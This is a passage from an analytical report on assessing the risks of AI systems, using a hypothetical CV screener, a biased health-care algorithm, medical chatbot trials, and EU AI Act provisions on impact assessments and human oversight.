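All three predicted reasonably well, so a developer could have defended any of them. Yet choosing a different one could nearly double the number of Black patients in the top group. Doctors corrected little of the original tool's bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, and the figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

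The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In a letter dated 25 October 2019, the day the study appeared, New York's financial and health departments told UnitedHealth Group to show that the tool did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. The departments called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

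The 84% measures how well the scores matched illness, not whether any patient became healthier. A count of chronic conditions is also only a proxy for need, though a closer one than cost.

An ordinary statistical comparison exposed the bias, so people who favour testing could reasonably cite this case too. But the comparison worked only because somebody had first asked what patients needed and chosen an outcome that reflected it. Interviews with patients probably wouldn't have found the problem, since a Black patient had no way of knowing that a healthier white patient had the same score. Starting from the people affected therefore requires data about them as well as conversations with them.

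The screener could have the same fault. Obermeyer and colleagues note that hiring tools often predict employers' past decisions or supervisors' ratings, which may already reflect bias. If the vendor took its "right answers" from recruiters who disliked career breaks, a screener that copied those answers would do very well in the test.

### Working out who is affected

*Risk Analysis Technique for the Evaluation of AI Technologies* sorts people by how they are involved, from the main agent, through those who take part intentionally and those who come across the activity by chance, to people elsewhere whose existence the agent may not even know about. Society, the economy and the natural environment form a further category. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) ask a different question about each risk: who decides to take it, who benefits and who is exposed to it? The two approaches fit together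 well:

| Person | Involvement | Decides? | Benefits? | Exposed to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who buys the screener | Main agent | Yes | Yes | A little |
| Recruiter | Takes part intentionally | On single files | Saves time | Yes, through blame and pressure |
| Applicant | Takes part in the hiring, perhaps unaware of the screener | No | If the result is right | Yes |
| Applicant's dependants | Indirect | No | If the applicant gets the job | Yes |
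| Suitable person who never applies | Elsewhere, perhaps unknown to the employer | No | No | Yes |

An assessor should begin with the people who are exposed to an AI system's risks but don't make the decisions about it. Douglas and colleagues argue that these people depend on the decision-makers and could be dominated by them, meaning that the decision-makers can settle what happens to them without giving them a say.

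The assessor also has to choose which groups to compare. Selbst and colleagues warn that a group can become "relevant" simply because its members already know the researchers or have a public voice. An employer with an active women's network will hear about maternity leave but may hear nothing from people who had a career break because of a prison sentence or a long illness. It may also be unable to distinguish them in its records from anyone else with a career gap.

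Records also leave some people out entirely. Everyone in Obermeyer and colleagues' study had insurance, so the study can't show how the tool would have treated uninsured people. Similarly, the employer's files contain only people who applied.

### Asking people, and letting them object

Consulting affected people well is difficult. In *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) list difficulties from their own experience, including the number of places and communities an AI system can affect, the skill needed to run a good discussion, and the gap in technical knowledge between a company and the public. They recommend prioritizing the people most at risk and using several methods, such as private conversations, public meetings and surveys.

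For the screener, the employer could interview twenty rejected applicants who had taken a career break, and ask a carers' organisation to find others who considered applying but decided against it. It could ask them what a gap in a CV fails to show, how they would notice a mistake and what they would do about it. These questions would be more useful than asking whether they trust AI.

Even when people are consulted before launch, they still need a way to object afterwards. For the court tools, Selbst and colleagues suggest interpretable models and a formal chance for the defence lawyer to contest the result before the judge. A rejected applicant would need to know that the employer used a screener and why it turned her down, and someone with the authority to change the decision in time would need to review her application. Article 86 of the AI Act provides part of this through a right to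 an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions.

Employers should be careful about using complaints to measure harm. Suppose that for every 1,000 applicants, recruiters wrongly reject 15 suitable people with career breaks. If one in five of them suspects a mistake, and one in five of those complains, the employer can expect 0.6 complaints per 1,000 applicants. Managers could easily conclude from so few complaints that applicants are satisfied.

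### Article 27 and ISO/IEC 42005

The EU AI Act adopts part of this approach. Article 9 makes the provider responsible for risk management, but Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. These deployers are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. High-risk systems in critical infrastructure are exempt.

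A city council that bought the screener would therefore have to do an assessment, but a private employer that provides no public service would not, even though its applicants could lose just as much.

The deployer has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system, for how long and how often;
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
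- how people will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and how people can complain.

The deployer can reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, but must update it when the facts change. It then sends the completed questionnaire to the market surveillance authority, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Where a data protection assessment already meets part of the duty, the rights assessment complements it. The authority doesn't have to approve the result, and the article doesn't require the deployer to consult anyone. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duty, says only that deployers could involve representatives of the people affected.

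The obligation starts on 2 December 2027, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). The Commission's AI Office is supposed to supply the questionnaire. The European Commission announced a draft in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, but does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

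Deployers who want to start early can draw on other resources. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out the main elements of a template. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, in Catalonia, combines the fundamental rights and data protection assessments and has a heading for the opinions of the people whose data the system uses. The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, has released a free desktop tool that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

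*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for researchers with EU funding, includes a section on participation, though it states that it is not official EU guidance. Rijo reports that the method for these researchers rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. Avoiding averages is sensible because an average would let a small effect on privacy offset a serious case of discrimination.

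ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is an international standard on assessing the impact of AI systems, and it is broader and weaker than Article 27:

| | Article 27 | ISO/IEC 42005:2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Certain deployers of high-risk systems | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI |
| Force | Legal duty | Voluntary guidance |
| Who might be affected | Categories of people and groups in the specific context | Individuals, groups and society |
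| Effects to record | Risks of harm | Benefits and harms, including those from failures and foreseeable misuse |
| Template | Commission draft | Example in an annex |

The standard contains guidance, not requirements, on when to do an assessment, when to repeat it, who should approve it and what to record about the system, its data and its setting. A private employer could use it to do voluntarily most of what Article 27 would require of a council.

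### Does consultation change designs?

The evidence for starting from the people affected is thin. The best example may still be the Haighmoor miners, whose own staffing plan worked well. At Duke, nurses and technicians changed how the hospital used the sepsis tool, but only after it had arrived. The home-care app suggests what can happen when designers don't understand the work. All three cases indicate that people close to a system know things its designers don't. None compares similar projects with and without a formal consultation, so they can't show how often consultation changes a design. All three also concern workers, whom an organisation can hear more easily than the strangers it rejects.

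Critics suspect that much consultation is for show. Allison-Hope and colleagues partly share this worry, but they blame regulation as well as companies. They argue that consultation done to satisfy a regulator can become disconnected from real decisions, and that people speak less freely when they expect somebody to scrutinise the record for years. They would rather let companies count the conversations they already have as consultation and report them in anonymous summaries.

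Most of these authors worked at Google, which has an interest in lighter rules, and private conversations would make it even harder for outsiders to tell whether anyone listened. A reasonable compromise is to keep the participants' names private but publish what they asked for, what the company changed, and what it refused and why. That would at least make it hard for a company that changed nothing to present the conversations as a success.

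The timing of consultation also matters. If the employer consults applicants after signing a three-year contract, the applicants can influence little beyond details such as the wording of the rejection email. Allison-Hope and colleagues say a risk process should allow "getting to no", so that a company can drop a product or rethink it completely.

### Choosing the harms and drawing a boundary

An assessor who starts from harm has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as harm. Selbst and colleagues describe how people sometimes declare a problem solved after redefining it to fit the solution they already have. The screener's vendor could report an error rate of 4% and leave out the 30% of applicants with a career break whom recruiters wrongly reject. A campaigner who dislikes the screener could also count every rejection as a harm, even when the applicant lacked a licence the job legally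 requires.

As a partial remedy, Allison-Hope and colleagues propose taking the list of harms from international human rights law, because no vendor or campaigner wrote it. They would then judge severity by how many people a harm affects, how grave it is and how far it can be put right. People could still disagree, because a list of rights doesn't settle how grave it is to lose one interview. The assessor can reduce that disagreement by agreeing with some of the people affected on how to measure gravity and writing this down before seeing any results, as a careful vendor would with its criteria for acceptable risk.

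The number of people affected may also have no obvious limit. *Risk Analysis Technique for the Evaluation of AI Technologies* traces the effects of AI to people who live near mines for data-centre materials, and even to changes in the local climate around a new building. These effects are real, but a firm that sells recruitment software can't investigate those mines.

Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can include everyone. They ask designers to draw the boundary around at least one technical and one social element, and to say where it lies. For the screener, the assessor could list every group it identifies, investigate those who face severe or irreversible harm that the vendor or employer can influence, and explain why it did not investigate the others. The assessor would then study rejected applicants in detail, but only note the miners in the file and perhaps ask the cloud supplier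 about them.

### The screener's file

On this view, the file would start with a list of the people affected, and the model's test results would come later as evidence about what might happen to them.

| People | What they could lose | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants with a career break | A fair chance at the job | Wrong rejections in each group, and interviews with rejected applicants | A second reading before the employer fills the job |
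| Applicants whose CVs the software misreads | The same | Comparison of the extracted text with the original CV | Another way to apply |
| Recruiters | Time to use their own judgement | Interviews away from their managers | A lower target |
| Suitable people who never apply | A job they might have got | The mix of applicants before and after the screener arrived | A different advert, or no screener |

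The other approaches are most likely to miss the last row, which can distort their figures. Of every 1,000 applicants, 50 have a career break, and the screener gets 20 of those 50 wrong, along with 20 of the other 950. Suppose word spreads that the employer's software penalizes career breaks, and only 20 of the next 1,000 applicants have one. At the same rates, the screener makes 8 errors in that group and about 21 among everyone else. The overall error rate falls from 4% to 2.9%, although the screener hasn't improved and more people who are suitable have given up on applying.

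To detect this, the employer would have to look at who applies as well as how the screener treats them. If the share of applicants with a career break fell from 80 in 1,000 in the year before the employer introduced the screener to 50 in 1,000 now, the drop is unlikely to be chance. It could still have another cause, such as a change in the advert or in the local job market.

The employer could test this by advertising similar jobs in two versions, chosen at random. One version would promise that a recruiter will read every application that shows a career break, without seeing the screener's recommendation. If noticeably more people with career breaks apply through that version, fear of the screener has probably been keeping some of them away. The employer couldn't offer a second reading to the people who stayed away, because it wouldn't know who they were, so it could only change the process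 and advertise again.

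## Do tests of a model predict what happens in use?

How much the choice among these four approaches matters depends partly on how well tests of a model predict what happens in use. Suppose that a screener which gets 4% of test applications wrong always led employers to get about 4% of their decisions wrong. An assessor could then test the model, report the figure and stop, because studying recruiters and applicants would hardly change it. But if employers using the same screener could get anywhere between 1% and 5% of their decisions wrong, the assessor would learn much less from the test about how many applicants lose out.

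A short formula separates what a model test measures from what it leaves out. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the AI system's output is right, $r$ the share of right outputs that people follow, and $s$ the share of wrong outputs that people correct. The share of right decisions is then

$$C = qr + (1-q)s$$

A test of the model estimates only $q$. If people follow every output, $r$ is 1, $s$ is 0, and their decisions are exactly as accurate as the model's outputs. For the screener, $q$ is 96%, so 40 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If recruiters again accept 5 of those 40 at ten files a day and 35 at three hundred, and overrule 1% of the correct recommendations at either workload, the employer makes about 15 wrong decisions per 1,000 at ten files a day and about 45 at three hundred. It would make 40 if it had no recruiters and followed every recommendation.

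Even $q$ can change between testing and use. If the vendor tested the screener on neatly typed CVs but applicants send photographs of theirs, the test figure is too optimistic even before any recruiter gets involved.

### Three levels of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, sort evaluations into three levels, each of which takes in more context. Their example is misinformation, and the screener fits the same scheme:

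| Level | Misinformation | Recruitment screener |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the system produce false statements? | How many recommendations are wrong? |
| Human interaction | Do the people who use this product believe them? | How many wrong recommendations do recruiters accept? |
| Systemic impact | Do false statements damage public knowledge or trust in the media? | Do some groups lose access to a whole line of work? |

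The third level covers effects that may show up only when many people use a system. Weidinger and colleagues mention, for example, the concern that everyone comes to rely on the same few algorithms. The screener wrongly rejects 40% of applicants with a career break. If five employers each made mistakes at that rate independently, a suitable person with such a break who applied to all five would be wrongly rejected by all of them about 1% of the time. If all five use the same screener and it treats the same CV the same way, the figure could approach 40%. An assessor who studied only one employer wouldn't see this effect.

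Weidinger and colleagues, who all worked at Google DeepMind, call capability tests "critical, but insufficient". They surveyed the safety evaluations of generative AI they knew of up to 10 October 2023 and found that most were capability tests. That count is now three years old. The view that capability tests are not enough has since become fairly uncontroversial among developers. Gandhi and colleagues point out that both Microsoft and Google DeepMind accept that harm depends on how the technology interacts with people and their surroundings. The size of the gap between test and use is still disputed, as is whether it is large enough to justify the expense of measuring it.

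### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured the gap in a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* describes the design. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave them medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

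Heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* adds the control group's results:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

According to Heise, the models named at least one relevant condition in 65–73% of the conversations. That is 22 to 30 percentage points lower than when they had the doctors' full description, because they were working from what a participant had typed. The rate fell by at least another 30 points between the model's reply and the participant's answer. In terms of the formula, the conversation lowered $q$, and people then followed a right answer only about half the time.

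People who don't know medicine don't know which details matter, and many participants gave the model incomplete information. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two participants with the same scenario, bleeding around the brain. One told GPT-4o that "the worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, and the model correctly advised seeking help immediately. The other described a "terrible headache", and the model suggested that it might be a migraine and advised rest in a dark room. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) explains that the replies also often mixed good and bad suggestions, which participants had trouble telling apart.

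Exam scores were no better at predicting users' results. Bean and colleagues compared the models' scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with the results of people using the same models. The models' exam scores were higher in 26 of 30 comparisons, and sometimes a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told Heise that the figure for the models "alone" is somewhat misleading, because people with expertise probably wrote those queries. Her point is fair, but it mostly helps to explain the gap. In a model test, an expert has usually already picked out the relevant facts, while someone asking a chatbot about a headache has to do so without that help.

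People who used a model were worse than the control group at naming the condition but about equally good at choosing what to do, and that choice determines whether a patient goes to hospital. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the models' knowledge didn't help people, but weaker evidence that the chatbots made them less safe. The participants were also acting out a script. Someone who is really ill knows more about the symptoms and has more reason to read the answer carefully, but may be frightened or in pain.

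### Have newer models closed the gap?

The 2024 models in the trial could already name a relevant condition 95% of the time, so better medical knowledge could not have narrowed the gap much. A newer model might still close it by asking better questions.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in July 2026 on four cases written to begin with a vague message and reveal the danger later. One patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and turns out to be a diabetic who has skipped insulin. In 9 of 12 first replies, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or regular medicines.

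When the researchers added a short instruction to ask about urgent signs first, the number of replies that gave early advice fell from 9 to 0. But only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines, so the instruction improved the order of the conversation more than its content. The models did better once the danger was apparent, correcting 8 of 9 unsafe plans, such as going to sleep, without the instruction.

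Hua and colleagues used scripts, simulated patients and only four cases, so their results can't be compared with the Oxford percentages. They do suggest that one cause of the Oxford result was still present in the summer of 2026: a model answering before it has enough information. They also suggest that the provider's instructions to a model can change this behaviour substantially, so an assessor who tests the model without those instructions would miss their effect.

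Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Earlier in 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health recommended too low a level of care in 51.6% of emergencies. That figure came from 64 responses to 16 versions of just four cases. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave other models similar and identical cases and varied the form of the answer. On one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 runs when it could answer freely, and in 0 of 25 when it had to pick a letter from A to D.

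Free-text answers aren't always more accurate, though. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the original 60 cases through six models, free-text answers scored slightly lower than lettered ones (78.7% against 81.8%). On the four emergencies, 17% of answers were scored "too low" in the original format and 50% in free text, but every one of those free-text answers told the patient to see a doctor the same day. The scoring scale had no level for this between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now". Because test scores can be wrong in either direction, an assessor can't correct them all by subtracting a fixed amount.

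Neither study tested newer models with members of the public, so they neither confirm nor overturn the Oxford figures. An assessor in December 2026 should treat those figures as measurements of three old models, and check whether information gets lost in the same way with any new one.

### The same accuracy with different results

The Oxford participants were amateurs. The broadest evidence on people working with AI is slightly older. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gathered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The comparisons use Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

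| Comparison | Hedges' $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
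| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. On creative tasks the pair did better than either alone, although this finding rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Showing people an explanation, or how confident the AI was, made no significant difference. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

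Two tasks from a single experiment are more useful here than the averages. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake and, separately, identified birds in photographs. The layout, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same for both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

An assessor who had only the model's score would have predicted the same result for both tasks. In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes, and more if they also overturned any of its right answers. In the review task, they overturned at least 5% of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the gap between test scores and results in use may grow as models overtake the people who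 supervise them, though experiments from before mid-2023 can't show whether that has happened.

More recent studies concentrate on doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered each of 16 questions alone, then saw a model's answer and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy improved, but they also relied on the model when they shouldn't have. No group got ordinary guidelines or a search engine when reconsidering their answers, so any source of help might have produced some of the improvement.

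People and AI systems together can also do better than either alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that pooled more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems on over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups did best because people and AI tended to make different mistakes, which cancelled out. Pooling diagnoses this way is quite different from giving a recruiter 96 seconds to accept or reject a single recommendation.

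### When test results do carry over

Some good examples also support model testing. In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston reported in *Science* that they had tested an OpenAI reasoning model, partly on the records of real patients whom the hospital's emergency department had already treated. They tested it at three points between the patients' arrival and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Its ability on textbook cases evidently carried over to untidy hospital records.

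The care programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is another example, but there the tool's bias carried over into use. The doctors changed the outcome so little that the tool's scores alone predicted the share of Black patients in the programme almost perfectly.

Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, draws the opposite lesson from a hiring tool that ranked candidates lower if they had attended a women's college. He argues that models can pass their technical tests and still do harm once an organisation with poor oversight deploys them. But a tester could have found this fault by changing the name of the college on otherwise identical CVs. The example shows that somebody ran the wrong tests, or too few, not that testing the model couldn't have predicted the harm.

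These cases differ mainly in who supplied the input and who acted on the output:

| Case | Who supplied the input | Who acted on the output | Did the model's result carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford trial | Members of the public | The same people | No, people did much worse |
| Emergency records | Hospital staff | Nobody, as treatment was over | Yes, for the diagnosis |
| Care programme | Insurance records | Doctors who changed little | Yes, including the bias |
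| Fake reviews | Researchers | People less accurate than the AI | Roughly |
| Birds | Researchers | People more accurate than the AI | No, people did better |

A test is most likely to predict what happens in use when the inputs come from the same kind of source in both, and when people pass on the output largely unchanged. Much of the evidence from cyber ranges should apply fairly well to similar networks, because the model acts on its target without a person in between.

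How well a test predicts use also depends on whether the assessor is worried about typical users or the most capable one. The Oxford participants had one attempt and no training. Someone who wants a model's help with an attack can keep rephrasing the question for days, and may well get close to the model's full ability. A test that draws out the model's best possible performance is therefore a reasonable guide to what a determined attacker could do, but it poorly predicts the help an ordinary patient will get.

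If the vendor tests the screener on real CVs that have gone through the same software, the test inputs should be quite similar to those in use. The tests won't predict what recruiters do with the output, because that depends on how many files they have.

### What Microsoft's simulated cases can support

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that simulates a panel of doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) is the company's announcement. The study is a good case for applying these distinctions because its results are impressive and its test is more realistic than an exam.

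*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the work, explains the method. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into encounters that unfold step by step. The doctor or AI system starts with a short summary and has to ask for everything else. A second model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. The score covers both the final diagnosis and the cost of the visits and tests. The published study added a set of more typical emergency cases, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

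| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Complex cases, physicians with books and online references | 83% | 36% |
| Complex cases, physicians without them | 83% | 22% |
| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The study supports the claim that, given accurate answers, MAI-DxO is much better than a generalist working alone at deciding what to ask, which tests to order and what the patient has. It also addresses part of Schmid's objection, since the system doesn't receive a complete description at the start.

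But the gatekeeper's answers still read like a medical record. A question about diabetes returns what the file contains, whereas Hua and colleagues' patient mentions a "sugar problem" and breathing that is "kinda weird". The study therefore can't show how well MAI-DxO would question a real patient. It also didn't compare the system with teams of specialists, who would normally see the hardest cases, or measure treatment or patients' health. Because a journal chose the cases for being instructive, they are also a poor basis for estimating how often the system would order needless tests for people with little wrong with them.

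Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which real patients talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. That will fill the most important gap, which is on the input side. But if the physicians don't see the system's advice before they decide, the study will measure $q$ under much better conditions without showing whether they would follow the advice when it is right and resist it when it is wrong, so $r$ and $s$ will remain unknown.

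### An experiment that would measure the gap

To measure the gap for one particular system, an assessor needs a set of cases with known right answers and four ways of running them:

| Condition | What it gives the assessor |
|---|---|
| The system alone, on cases that specialists wrote up | The usual test score |
| The system alone, on cases as real users enter them | What goes missing at the input |
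| People with their usual tools and no AI | The standard the system has to beat |
| People with the system, at their normal workload | The result in use |

Participants should be randomly assigned to work with or without the system. Some studies instead have each person answer alone and then look at the AI's advice. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), for example, physicians wrote a treatment plan using ordinary references and could revise it after seeing the AI's recommendation. This design needs fewer participants because each person serves as their own comparison. But people who have already written down an answer have a reason to defend it. A recruiter who sees "reject" before opening the CV has no earlier answer to defend, so the employer should run the test in the order its recruiters actually work.

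The main practical obstacle is the number of files needed. To estimate the share of wrong recommendations that recruiters accept to within about 10 percentage points, the employer needs roughly 96 wrong recommendations. At an error rate of 4%, that means 2,400 files for each workload tested. This would take 8 person-days if each recruiter handles 300 files a day, but 240 if each handles ten. The employer could save time by planting far more errors, but recruiters who notice that half the recommendations are wrong will start checking all of them. It should also spread the files over many recruiters, because one person's decisions would mostly reflect how careful that person is.

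Experiments with real users are feasible even in medicine. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of a chatbot they had developed with the community it was for, described in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*. A recruitment trial should be easier to arrange, because the employer can use invented applicants and no one would lose a job as a result.

The employer wouldn't have to repeat the whole experiment whenever the vendor changes the model. The vendor can rerun the tests of the system alone in an afternoon. If the new version makes the same kinds of mistake at about the same rate, the old figures for recruiters are probably still good enough. If it makes new kinds of mistake, as the screener did when it began to mark down career breaks, the recruiters may never have seen such errors, and the employer needs to test them again.

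## Can a human overseer count as a safeguard?

An assessor can assume that human review catches errors without testing whether it does. Suppose the vendor's risk file for a CV screener says that a recruiter reviews every recommendation and catches 80% of the wrong ones. This reduces the calculated errors from 40 to 8 per 1,000 recommendations, even if the recruiters never open a CV. If the vendor had decided in advance to accept up to 10 errors per 1,000, the screener now passes without any change to the model or to the recruiters' workload.

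The estimate of residual risk depends largely on the share of errors that human overseers catch, and an assessor can enter that figure without measuring it.

### What a reviewer adds and removes

Rearranging the formula for right decisions gives the number of errors left after a review. Let $E$ be the number of wrong outputs, $d$ the share of them that the reviewer catches, $C$ the number of correct outputs and $w$ the share of those that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then

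$$\text{remaining errors} = E(1-d) + Cw$$

For the screener, $E$ is 40 and $C$ is 960. If recruiters wrongly overturn 2% of the correct recommendations, the results are:

| Share of errors caught | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct recommendations overturned | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 80% | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| 48% | 21 | 19 | 40 |
| 40% | 24 | 19 | 43 |

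Recruiters who catch 40% of the errors leave the employer with more mistakes than it would have had without them. They reduce the total only if $d$ is greater than $Cw/E$, which is 48% here.

That threshold rises as the model improves. If a new version makes 10 errors in 1,000 recommendations and recruiters still overturn 2% of the correct ones, they add about 20 errors. Even if they caught all 10 of the model's errors, the total would rise. The employer might keep its recruiters for other reasons, but it couldn't claim that they reduce errors unless they became much more selective about what they overturn.

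The total also doesn't show what happens to wrong rejections, the more serious kind of error. Suppose 30 of the 40 errors are wrong rejections, and recruiters catch 40% of each kind. If all 19 of the recruiters' own mistakes turn correct rejections into interviews, wrong rejections fall from 30 to 18, even though total errors rise to 43. If all 19 instead reject candidates who were correctly selected for interview, wrong rejections rise to 37. An employer could therefore let a single recruiter change a rejection to an interview, but require a second opinion to change an interview to a rejection.

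### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems, which will include hiring tools from December 2027. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows no changes from the Digital Omnibus. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. The overseer is therefore expected to deal with part of the residual risk.

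The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. It has to identify them before it sells the system, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* also explains. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
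- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without enough independent checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

A recruiter could have all five abilities and still accept 35 of the 40 wrong recommendations. The word "effectively" is the closest the article comes to requiring results, but the article doesn't specify what share of errors the overseer must catch or describe a test.

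The duty on automation bias is especially modest. The article requires only that people can remain aware of it, although VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things oversight must ensure. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, say that, to their knowledge, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the Act names no other. They quote an earlier European Parliament opinion that went further, warning that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective and calling for safety by design as well as training. The Act's recitals no longer contain that warning.

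Laux and Ruschemeier also think the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. It falls on the provider, but the bias occurs among the deployer's staff, whose motivation and working conditions contribute to it. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't repeat the duty about bias. An employer can therefore appoint well-qualified recruiters and then give them 96 seconds per file.

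Enforcement would be difficult too. A regulator would have to show that a recruiter followed the screener because of automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased person would have decided.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum uses where they consider it disproportionate. Separate confirmation matters because a second check is worth much less if the same pressure weakens both, as in the example of two recruiters facing the same deadline.

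### The draft standard on human oversight

European standards bodies are writing a standard to turn these duties into engineering requirements, and they have reorganised it during 2026. They had planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together in prEN 18229-1, and Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), still referred to it under that title in December 2025. But the draft of part 1 released for comment in May 2026, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers only logging, and human oversight is now in part 3, prEN 18229-3. The German standards body released the draft of part 3 on 7 August and took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

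The draft of part 3 sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. For the screener, these could mean re-reading a sample of last month's rejections, sending doubtful files to a recruiter, and having a recruiter look at every recommendation. These measures protect different people. Reviewing the monthly sample might reveal that the screener treats career breaks badly, but probably too late to help the applicants whose files were sampled.

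Under risk management, the draft also covers overload, the time people need to react, and cases where nobody can technically intervene in real time, a problem that is especially serious for AI agents. DIN's contents list also includes sections on testing for automation bias and on limits to residual risk where the deployer carries out the oversight, both of which are relevant to the recruiter's place in the risk file. A test would improve on Article 14's requirement of awareness if the final text makes clear what counts as passing.

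Calculating $d$ or $w$ requires a record of what the screener recommended and what the recruiter decided. The draft includes a section on logging events that help deployers monitor a system's operation. The draft is not due for publication until May 2027, but an employer can start keeping these records now.

### Why attentive people miss errors

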